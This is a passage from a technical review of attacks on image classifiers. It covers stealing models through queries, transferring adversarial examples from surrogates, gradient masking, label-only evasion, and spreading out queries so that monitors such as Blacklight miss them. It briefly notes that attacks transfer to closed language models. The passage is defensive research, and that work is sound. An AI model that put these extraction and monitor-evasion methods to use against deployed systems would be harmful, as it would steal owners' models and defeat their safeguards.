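On traffic signs, adversarial examples made with the highest-fidelity copy transferred worst to the original. Juuti and colleagues suggest that colour-shifted queries raised fidelity because the photographs differed greatly in contrast. Such queries help a copy match the target's response to lighting, but they provide little information about the boundaries between classes.

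An attacker who accepts any wrong class could succeed with a very rough copy. In one test, a copy with only 39.6% fidelity to a traffic-sign network produced image changes that fooled the network every time. However, the budget for changes was generous, and even copies trained on five images per class, with no further queries, fooled the network about 91% of the time.

In tests by Juuti and colleagues, training surrogates on the target's probabilities instead of its labels improved transfer more than fidelity. With 50 digit images per class, the switch raised the share of altered images that fooled the target from 48% to 65%. Across their tests on digits and traffic signs, it raised fidelity by at most three percentage points. Unlike labels, probabilities contain information about how quickly the target's answer would change as the image is altered.

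Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, recently reran several of these attacks. A spiking neural network passes information between neurons as on/off pulses. The version they tested converts each pixel into random pulses, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. For networks that classify pictures of clothing, the method that moves images towards random classes gave these results:

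| Target | Fidelity | Images given the chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Spiking network | 79.2% | 21.5% |

The copies were almost equally faithful, but the changes transferred less than half as often to the spiking network as to the ordinary one. To find out whether noise in the labels was responsible, Moshruba and Parsa attacked a spiking digit classifier with Papernot's method, sending each image five times and keeping the most common label. With the same total number of queries, fidelity stayed at about 90%, while the share of images that got the chosen wrong class rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, close to the 11.4% for an ordinary network. The noise had made the copy's gradients less useful without making the copy less faithful on ordinary images.

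Two copies with similar overall fidelity may also disagree with the original on different inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reached this conclusion by comparing extraction attacks on tables, medical images and text, but it leaves the effect on adversarial transfer open.

### Matching the target's architecture

Juuti and colleagues also copied five digit classifiers of increasing depth. The simplest had a single layer, which makes it a linear classifier, and the deepest had three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. When the copy had the same architecture as the target, altered images fooled the target at these rates:

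| Layers in the target and the copy | Parameters | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,851 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 159,011 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 1,090,171 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 486,011 | 36.3% |
| 5 | 488,571 | 15.5% |

The linear classifier was by far the easiest to evade through a copy, as the common claim predicts. But the low evasion rates for the deeper networks are partly due to a weak attack. With tuned training, more queries and steps towards random classes, Juuti and colleagues fooled a digit-recognition network with 486,011 parameters 87.7% of the time.

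Juuti and colleagues found that giving the copy a different architecture from the target made transfer worse in 19 of 20 combinations. For a five-layer target, adversarial examples made on a one-layer copy transferred about two-thirds less often than those made on a five-layer copy. This seems to conflict with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simple surrogates work best, but both results could be right. Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation within each type of model, whereas Juuti and colleagues varied the number and kind of layers, and a surrogate can have the same layers as the target and still be strongly regularised.

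An attacker with an exact copy of a network would not need to rely on transfer, because the copy would have the same gradients as the target. They would still have to search for a good attack, and the number of queries needed to make the copy would be hard to justify. Ito and colleagues needed billions of queries even for small digit networks, whereas the rough copy of the traffic-sign network took about 111,000, and attacks built on it produced the chosen mistake 84.8% of the time.

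### Commercial vision services

Attackers usually know much less about a commercial service than researchers know about their own test models. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image services from Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained their surrogates on public photographs instead of the services' answers, so the surrogates were not copies. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack on each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender, with 200 original images per task.

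The attacks performed poorly on average, but every type had statistically significant success, and some combinations worked reliably. No architecture was always the best surrogate. A moderately deep surrogate could outperform both shallower and deeper ones, so Mao and colleagues reject the advice to choose the simplest surrogate. Like Juuti and colleagues, they measured complexity by network size, not regularisation.

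One-step attacks transferred better to the services than iterated ones. Juuti and colleagues had found the opposite on digits, where one-step changes fooled the target 24.4% of the time and iterated changes 57.4%. Their surrogates were trained on the target's outputs, so following the surrogate's gradients closely may have helped. Against an unrelated model, the extra steps may mostly exploit quirks of the surrogate. A single sign step also changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, and Mao and colleagues found that transfer depended more on the Euclidean length of the change than on the largest change to any pixel.

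Adversarial inputs found on open language models have also transferred to closed ones.

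## Does training against evasion make a model easier to copy?

Adversarial training may make a model slightly easier to copy, but the evidence is limited and conflicting. Comparing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one is the most direct test of a trade-off, because the architecture stays fixed and only the robustness changes. The evidence is better on whether a copy inherits the target's robustness. Copies made with ordinary queries lose nearly all of it, while copies made with queries near the decision boundary can keep more than half.

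### Eight retrained targets

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and street-level photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They copied each classifier with Knockoff Nets, which queries a target with unrelated images. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN targets were pre-trained ResNet-34 networks. The attacker sent them shrunken ImageNet photographs and trained a VGG-16 surrogate on the probabilities they returned.

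To make the robust targets, Khaled and colleagues altered the training images with a one-step or an iterated gradient attack, added the altered images to the training set and retrained. On SVHN they did this with both attacks at four perturbation budgets. The table shows the accuracy of the copies for the ordinary target and some of the eight retrained ones:

| Target | Target's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 | 50,000 |
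|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| One-step attack, budget 0.10 | 96.4% | 62.9% | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| One-step attack, budget 0.15 | 96.4% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| Iterated attack, budget 0.05 | 96.4% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Iterated attack, budget 0.10 | 96.5% | 65.4% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Average of all eight retrained | 96.4% | 61.9% | 75.1% | 85.6% |

Fidelity and accuracy differed by no more than a point throughout. At 15,000 queries, copies of retrained targets were on average 4.8 points more accurate than copies of the ordinary target. At 50,000 queries the gap was 1.3 points, and one retrained target was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Khaled and colleagues report the same pattern on the other two data sets, where copies of retrained targets were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary ones.

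The differences are modest, and all eight SVHN comparisons use the same ordinary target, so one unlucky training run of that target could make every retrained model look easier to copy. The published table may also contain an error. At a budget of 0.03, the results for the two attacks match to the last digit at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries.

### Were the targets robust?

A bigger problem is that Khaled and colleagues made the altered images before retraining began. Standard adversarial training makes new ones at every step, aimed at the model's current parameters. A model can learn to handle a fixed set of altered inputs without becoming robust.

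The tilted linear classifier from the earlier two-feature example can remain just as fragile after retraining. Its score is x₁ + 10x₂, with the positive examples at (1, 0) and the negative ones at (−1, 0). An attack that lowers x₂ by 0.2 for positive examples and raises it by 0.2 for negative ones always succeeds. Retraining on the original and altered points could produce the score x₁ − 10x₂, which classifies all of them correctly. But changing x₂ by 0.1 in the opposite direction would then take any original example to the boundary.

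*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that adversarial training on MNIST makes a model robust to white-box attacks if the training examples come close to maximising the model's loss. Examples made in advance may no longer do this once the model's parameters change. The paper also notes that MNIST is unusually easy, since rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

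Khaled and colleagues tested their target models with one-step and iterated attacks, none as strong as AutoAttack, and the retrained models withstood them far better than the ordinary ones. The retrained SVHN models were also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. The altered images may have worked mainly as extra training data, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about robustness.

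### A result in the opposite direction

Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, present adversarial training as a defence against extraction. They combined three attacks to make the altered images and kept adding new ones during training. To copy the targets, they used the method that creates queries by moving images towards randomly chosen classes, and gave each surrogate the same architecture as its target. The copies had these accuracies:

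| Data | Labels, ordinary target | Labels, adversarially trained | Scores, ordinary target | Scores, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.23% | 88.93% | 95.58% | 91.89% |
| Clothing | 79.33% | 77.87% | 81.44% | 82.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.80% | 42.05% | 43.97% | 43.14% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 51.27% | 47.22% | 55.76% | 54.86% |

Copies of the adversarially trained targets were less accurate in seven of the eight cases, by 1.6 points on average over all eight. Those targets may have been harder to copy, or adversarial training may have made the targets themselves less accurate, in which case even a perfectly faithful copy would be less accurate. Fidelity would help separate the two explanations, but Chakraborty and colleagues left out the detailed fidelity results because these followed the same trend as accuracy.

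The two studies could both be right, because they used different queries. Moving an image slightly towards another class is informative if the target's label changes. A robust target keeps the same label under larger changes, so more of these queries may return a label the attacker already had. Knockoff Nets uses unrelated photographs as queries instead of making small changes to an image, so this would not affect it.

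*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also lists adversarial training as a defence against extraction and says it can substantially raise the attacker's costs, but the methods it describes differ from training a model to resist evasion. One uses adversarial examples to train a network whose scores are less useful to an attacker, and another trains a separate detector of suspicious queries.

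### Why an ordinary copy is fragile

A copy can match a robust model's accuracy without matching its robustness. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier findings that training on unaltered data alone does not produce a robust model. An attacker who queries a robust target with ordinary photographs gets mostly correct labels for them. Training a copy on these labeled photographs is therefore much like ordinary training, and the copy's decision boundary can pass very close to the data even if the target's does not.

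Their main target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent. The attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were not in the target's training set, and a surrogate pre-trained on other photographs. At the end of the attack, the copies compared with the target as follows:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.92% | – | 47.90% |
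| Copy from ordinary images, labels | 74.12% | 81.58% | 1.92% |
| Copy from ordinary images, scores | 75.84% | 82.22% | 0.36% |
| Copy from Papernot's synthetic queries, labels | 63.96% | 71.36% | 12.08% |
| Copy from uncertain examples, labels | 71.50% | 82.34% | 29.12% |

The copies made from ordinary images agreed with the target about as often as the copy in the last row, but had almost no robustness. Fidelity on ordinary images evidently does not show whether a copy is robust.

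This seems to contradict Khaled and colleagues, who report that copies of their adversarially trained targets were as robust as the targets. The results may differ because the copies were tested differently. Khaled and colleagues say their copies resisted adversarial examples because those examples were crafted to fool the target, so their test measured only whether attacks transfer. Li and colleagues used a much harder test, attacking each copy directly with its own gradients. Khaled and colleagues did find that copies of adversarially trained targets were more robust than copies of ordinary ones, so some resistance to transferred attacks may carry over, but their results don't show that a copy inherits robustness to white-box attacks.

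### Queries near the boundary

Li and colleagues' own attack sends the target inputs that the current copy finds as confusing as possible. With ten classes, the ideal query is an image to which the copy gives a probability of 10% for each class. The attacker starts from a real image, adds a little noise and takes ten small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓD(xₜ)))

D measures how far the copy's probabilities are from equal, and Π keeps the change to each colour value within 8/255. The attacker then queries the target for the label and trains the copy on it.

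With one feature and two classes, querying the point where the copy is most uncertain resembles a bisection. Suppose the target's boundary is at 0.5 and the copy's is at 0.6. The copy is most uncertain at 0.6, so the attacker queries that point. The target classifies it as positive, and training on that label moves the copy's boundary down. An adversarial example would instead lie past the copy's boundary, well inside the wrong class. Li and colleagues argue that training on such examples lowers ordinary accuracy and leads to overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues.

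An attacker could also use the target to label the images and then apply adversarial training to the copy. In the Li experiments, a copy made this way had 30.4% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, about the same as the copy from uncertain examples, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 63.5% compared with 71.2%. With further training, its robustness fell to 23.4%.

When Li and colleagues used the same method on an ordinary target, the copy was not robust either, so the robustness must come from the target's answers and not from the uncertain examples alone.

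The attacker needed only 5,000 images but up to a million queries, because the attack altered every image afresh in each of up to 200 rounds. The choice of images also affected the copy's accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 21.3% with photographs from STL-10, a similar collection, and 14.7% with images of house numbers.

In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a more robust copy without real images. They argue that aiming for equal probabilities pushes the queries towards the few places where all the classes meet. Their method starts with images from a generator trained on the copy. It then changes them to maximise the entropy of the copy's probabilities instead, which is high whenever several classes are plausible, and puts no limit on how far an image may change. The queries then spread out along the boundaries.

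Their copy reached 77.86% ordinary accuracy and 39.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.57% and 47.91% for the target. The attack used 38.4 million queries, all answered with labels. Halving the queries lowered ordinary accuracy by about two to four points and robustness by three to five. When they reran Li and colleagues' attack, the copy reached 67.31% ordinary accuracy and 28.33% under AutoAttack, close to the original robustness figure.

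A robust copy is also more useful for evasion. Yuan and colleagues used several copies to craft altered images, changing each colour value by up to 8/255, and sent the images to a robust target. Images made with their own copy succeeded 24.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% to 14.5% for images made with copies from three earlier data-free extraction attacks. A white-box attack on the target succeeded 31.3% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found on ImageNet that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those built on ordinary ones.

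### Are the most robust targets easiest to copy?

Li and colleagues used the same kind of ResNet-18 surrogate to copy four CIFAR-10 targets, and the more robust targets tended to have less faithful copies. This suggests that robustness does not make models easier to copy.

| Target | Target under AutoAttack | Copy's fidelity | Copy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, projected gradient descent | 47.90% | 82.34% | 29.12% |
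| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.62% | 79.58% | 27.52% |
| WideResNet-28-10, projected gradient descent | 50.92% | 79.40% | 25.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 52.16% | 78.26% | 27.26% |

Four targets are too few to establish a trend, and the two WideResNets also differ from the surrogate in architecture. All four are robust, so the comparison doesn't show how they would rank against an ordinary model. Still, the results give no sign that more robustness makes a model easier to copy.

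### Smoother boundaries or more informative scores?

Two mechanisms could make a robust model easier to copy. The first is a smoother boundary. If a target gives the same label to every input within some distance of a query, one answer holds for all of them, and the surrogate has fewer small irregularities to learn. This would help most when queries are scarce, which fits the shrinking advantage on SVHN. But none of these studies measured whether targets with smoother boundaries were copied more successfully. And robust classification can require a more complicated boundary than ordinary accuracy does, as the earlier example of three points and a bent line showed.

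The second mechanism is more informative scores. An attacker who receives probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005 learns little more than the label, while one who receives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 also learns which classes the target treats as similar. Khaled and colleagues suspected that adversarial training changes the probabilities in a way that helps an attacker, but they did not test this by repeating their attacks with labels alone.

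Other evidence on scores is mixed. In the RADEP experiments, adversarial training reduced the copies' accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the target returned labels and by 1.1 points when it returned scores. A smaller reduction with scores is what one would expect if robust models had more informative scores, but the results on digits were the opposite. Li and colleagues agree that robust models give less certain predictions, but say this makes the scores harder to learn from. In their experiments with ordinary images, scores raised fidelity by less than a point. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) found that models whose robustness extends better to new data spread their predicted labels more evenly over adversarial examples. This finding concerns labels on altered inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about scores on a copier's queries.

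Adversarial training has a better-established effect on membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites work showing that adversarial training makes this easier, and suggests that overfitting and memorisation explain such interactions between defences and attacks. But recognising training records doesn't give an attacker a copy of the model, so this finding doesn't settle the question about extraction.

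### Do defences against copying change robustness?

How an extraction defence affects evasion depends on what it alters. If a service adds noise to its scores but keeps the label, every margin stays the same, and any input that fooled the model before still does. The noise hinders only attackers who estimate gradients from the scores, so the apparent robustness is gradient masking. Li and colleagues' attack needs only labels, so the noise doesn't stop it.

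Changing the labels could make evasion easier. RADEP rates a query as more suspicious when the model's confidence is low, and may respond by adding noise or flipping the label. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the bank's loan filter reversed its decision whenever the score was between −2 and 2. The refused applicant with a score of −14 would need to gain only 12 points to be approved, instead of just over 14. An honest applicant with a score of 1 would be refused. Chakraborty and colleagues list accuracy, fidelity and watermark detection as their main measures, none of which would show a change in robustness to evasion.

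Defences that monitor for suspicious queries need not change the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, one such defence, PRADA, recognised every uncertain example after 6,180 queries, but missed all of them once the attacker added random rotations, flips and noise. Another, SEAT, bans accounts that send many similar inputs. This could also slow evasion attacks that search for the decision boundary by trial and error, but an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, and an adversarial input prepared on a copy of the model needs to be sent only once.

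## Does opacity protect a model?

Opacity gives a model some protection, mostly through secrecy. Complexity adds very little because attackers can query a model or follow its gradient without understanding it. Keeping the parameters secret denies attackers exact gradients, but they can partly make up for this by using a copy of the model or attacks that need only its predicted labels. Some models have gradients that are useless to an attacker, but this stops only attacks that rely on gradients.

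### Attacking a model that nobody understands

Somebody who understood a loan network could explain why it refused an applicant. An attacker only needs to know which way to change the application, and software can calculate that. Take the small network from the extraction example:

f = 1 + 3 · max(0, x + 2y − 4) − 2 · max(0, 3x − y − 3)

At (5, 0) both neurons are on, so the gradient of the score is 3 × (1, 2) − 2 × (3, −1) = (−3, 8). The attacker can therefore raise the score by lowering x and raising y, without knowing what x and y stand for. A network with 21 million parameters requires far more arithmetic, but standard training software already does it, because training uses the same kind of calculation.

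An attacker doesn't need to understand a model to copy it, either. In the Oliynyk experiments, a copy made with only 5,000 labels agreed with a network of that size on 91% of test images.

Many real attackers don't use gradients. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of a deployed detector of phishing pages. The study found a few pages that attackers had altered to evade the detector, but none used a published attack. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

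A model's complexity can hinder its owner more than an attacker. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* gives the example of a traffic-sign network that an attacker has trained to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The network handles ordinary signs correctly, so its owner is very unlikely to notice. The review suggests splitting a system into small models where possible, because people may be able to check each one.

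### Gradients that carry no signal

Gradient masking can make a fragile model look robust, and one feature is enough to show how. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x − 0.9 and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The decision boundary is at x = 0.45, so an input at 0.52 has a margin of 0.07. The owner now tries to block gradient attacks by rounding x down to the nearest tenth before computing the score:

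| x | Rounded x | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Negative |
| 0.49 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Negative |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Positive |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Positive |

The score is now a step function. Its slope is zero between the jumps, so a gradient attack that starts at 0.52 doesn't move. But lowering x to 0.49 changes the answer, because the rounding has moved the boundary from 0.45 to 0.5 and reduced this input's margin from 0.07 to 0.02. Someone who tested the model only with gradient attacks would conclude that it had become more robust.

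An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it. The rounded value is always close to x, so the attacker calculates the slope as if there were no rounding and gets 2. Because the slope is positive, the attacker lowers x in steps of 0.01, to 0.51, 0.50 and then 0.49, where the answer changes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method on much larger models. They ran the input through the real model, including the part that blocks the gradient, but replaced that part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to resist white-box attacks but came with no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially.

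One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, works much like the rounding example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged. The table compares the accuracy that the designers of three defences reported under attack with what Athalye and colleagues found:

| Defence | Reported | After the new attack |
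|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical images (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

Random resizing masks the gradient differently. The gradient for one random size may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws and follows the average.

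Both defences that survived were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone.

Masking often leaves signs that a tester can look for. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should never do worse. But when the designers of thermometer encoding tested their adversarially trained model, images made on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

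- One-step attacks work better than iterated ones.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Attacks still fail on some inputs when there is no limit on the change.

A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network. Their paper, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), warns that researchers have wrongly treated this list of signs as a conclusive test.

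### Evasion from labels alone

An attacker who gets only hard labels can evade a model without using gradients. In the rounding example, suppose the attacker knows that 0.52 is positive and 0.42 is negative. The attacker queries the midpoint, 0.47, and gets a negative answer, then queries 0.495, halfway between 0.47 and 0.52, and gets another. After two queries, the attacker has an input that evades the model and differs from 0.52 by only 0.025.

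With more features, the attacker also has to find a good direction. Take the three-feature linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), starting from the input (1, 0, 0). The attacker changes every feature by the same amount, tries different combinations of plus and minus, and measures how far the input must move before the label changes:

| Direction | Change needed in each feature |
|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | The label never changes |
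| (−, +, +) | 0.4 |
| (−, −, +) | 2 |
| (−, +, −) | 0.286 |

The attacker flips one sign at a time and keeps the flip only if it shortens the distance. The last row shows the best possible attack when the budget limits the largest single change, and it matches the result the margin formula gave from the weights. Finding this attack takes about 23 queries if the attacker locates each useful distance to within 0.001. Most flips that don't help take only one query, because the attacker can check whether the label changes at the best distance so far.

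A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so flipping them one at a time would take too many queries. The RayS attack flips large blocks of values first and then smaller ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that searches of this kind approach the sign of the true gradient given enough queries. They also cite experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time with the correct signs for only the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's entries.

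Older attacks used queries less efficiently. The Boundary Attack, an early decision-based attack, takes random steps along the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) criticises it for ignoring what earlier queries revealed. Another attack, SignOpt, typically tries 200 random directions before each update, so ten updates take at least 2,000 queries.

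Recent evasion attacks aim to use far fewer queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) says that the practical limit on a paid service is often from a few hundred queries to under a few thousand, and it tests its attack with fewer than 1,000. Liu and colleagues designed their attack partly for use with fewer than 100. By comparison, Ito and colleagues needed billions of queries to copy small networks almost exactly from labels. Hiding the scores and parameters therefore hinders exact copying much more than it hinders evasion.

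### How much does a secret defence help?

Secrecy matters most to an attacker who cannot query the target and has to transfer attacks from a surrogate model. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum asked what such an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence against adversarial inputs. The attacker can use a surrogate with or without such a defence, and wants the kind whose attacks work best against the target.

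They tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Of these, 18 served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows the average share of images misclassified, with a range for the three defended surrogates on each data set:

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
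| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70–28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43–21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58–32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75–32.72% |

Attackers did better on average when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates beat the best of the defended surrogates by 49.2 points against undefended targets. Against defended targets, the worst of the defended surrogates beat the undefended ones by 4.6 points. On ImageNet, the corresponding gaps were 25.1 points for undefended targets and 1.7 points for defended ones. Two of the weaker attacks did not always follow this pattern.

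Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to work out what the owner loses by disclosing the choice. In their Nash game, the attacker and the owner choose at the same time, and each picks the best strategy given the other's. In their Stackelberg game, the owner chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, these are the shares of ImageNet images misclassified:

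| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner has to disclose the choice of model, a defended model is best. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and fools the target on 36.41% of images, which is the value of the Stackelberg game.

If the choice is secret, the owner can do slightly better by using an undefended model some of the time. Suppose the owner does this with probability p. The attacker's two options give

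undefended surrogate: 58.16p + 30.01(1 − p)

defended surrogate: 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

These are equal, at 36.07%, when p is about 21.5%. This is the value of the Nash game. The attacker cannot do better with either surrogate, so secrecy gains the owner 0.34 percentage points.

The same attack gives a different result on CIFAR-10, where a defended target is better for the owner whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The owner therefore always defends, and the attacker uses a defended surrogate. Both games have a value of 29.47%, so disclosure does not hurt the owner.

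With nine attacks on each of two data sets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases. In those cases, the model lost between 0.05 and 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.02 and 0.64 points on ImageNet. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the model's score by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 test images.

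The results support the claim that secrecy can help, but the benefit is tiny compared with that of having a defence. In the ImageNet game, an owner who openly uses a defended model loses 36.41% of images, while one who openly uses an undefended model loses 58.16%. In the Nash game, the owner benefits from secrecy only by sometimes using an undefended model, which is a real risk. Hiding the defence of a model that always has one helps only if attackers guess wrong, but the benefit is then larger. An attacker who wrongly used an undefended surrogate with VNI-FGSM would fool a defended target on 15.68% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 29.47%.

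The only secret in Fenaux and colleagues' study is whether the target has a defence. They did not compare simple models with complex ones or measure the effect of hiding a model's architecture or parameters. They suggest that owners could gain more by mixing several defences, but did not test this.

### Secrecy and query limits as one layer

The stronger case for secrecy is that it forces attackers to use a service the owner controls. An attacker who has the parameters can search for an adversarial input on their own computer, but one without them has to send queries, which the owner can count, slow down or refuse.

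Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on evasion has neglected this advantage. Athalye and colleagues maintain that a convincing test should let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm, and should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Eykholt and colleagues reply that such tests assume that nothing else protects the model, whereas in practice it is one part of a larger system. They disagree partly about what the test is for. Unlimited attacks show whether a model is robust, but an owner deciding whether to launch a service also needs to know whether anyone could carry out the attack unnoticed. A query limit helps only if the model runs on the owner's servers, because an attacker can query a model on their own phone as often as they like.

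To show how visible an attack can be, Eykholt and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with Square Attack, which uses confidence scores but no gradients. Without monitoring, the attack fooled the network in all 100 trials, after 72 queries on average. They then added Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when a query is very similar to a recent one. With a memory of 50 queries, it caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials.

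The perfect success rate without monitoring is suspicious, because Square Attack had lowered accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32% in a separate test on the same network. Repeating the attack until it succeeded may have changed the images by more than the original budget allowed. Even so, the trials show that this kind of search produces many similar queries.

An attacker can hide the search by sending unrelated images between the suspicious ones. Eykholt and colleagues found that attacks nearly always succeeded with gaps of more than 35 unrelated rounds. At that spacing, an attack that needed 15 rounds would require over 500 unrelated images. The attacker also has to guess how long the detector's memory is. Changing the search itself can also defeat detection. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

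Monitoring is useful only if it does not flag ordinary customers. Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. But these were test sets, and real customers might set off false alarms by sending the same photograph twice or several pictures of the same thing.

Query limits affect some attacks much more than others. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day:

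| Attack | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient label-only evasion of one image | Under 1,000 | Less than a day |
| Approximate copy of an image classifier | 5,000 | 5 days |
| Near-exact copy of a small four-layer network | 5.3 billion | About 14,500 years |

The last attack would take only about seven months with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic attributed to three laboratories in February 2026. Eykholt and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring for suspicious queries doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate model on ordinary queries and attacking the surrogate offline.

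### Why not rely on secrecy?

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptographic system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* applies this principle to machine learning and recommends assuming that attackers know which type of defence a system uses. Cryptographers can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked model means training a new one, and adversarial inputs made for the old model may also work on the new one.

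Models and their outputs do leak. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A malicious visitor could have used these to download information about Clearview's models. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to design messages that evaded the filter.

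Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The designers of the seven defences that relied on gradient masking presumably tested them in good faith, and Athalye and colleagues could find their errors because the methods were published. If thermometer encoding had been a company secret, the company's customers might have gone on believing that the adversarially trained version was 80% accurate under attack, when the true figure was 30% or lower. Athalye and colleagues recommend releasing the code and a trained model with any claim of robustness, but at the time only four of the nine defences came with complete source code.

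Outside testing can also lead to a better defence. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the designers of AI-Guardian, a defence with known flaws, improved it after publication by working with the people who had attacked it.

An owner can test a model on the assumption that attackers know everything about it and still withhold its parameters to slow them down. The results of Fenaux and colleagues are consistent with this approach, since secrecy added a little protection to a defence that already worked without it.

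### Do interpretable models have to be exposed?

Secrecy is harder to maintain when the owner has to explain decisions, because some explanations reveal a lot about the model. A gradient explanation tells the user how much each feature affects the score. For the loan filter, it would say that each additional thousand dollars of income adds 1 point, each thousand dollars of debt subtracts 2, and each year in the job adds 3. These are the model's weights. If the service also returns the refused applicant's score of −14, the attacker can work out the constant:

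−14 − (50 − 2 × 15 + 3 × 2) = −40

An attacker can copy the whole model from one explained decision, but needed four queries when only scores were visible. For a linear model with 784 input pixels, explanations reduce the number of queries from 785 to one.

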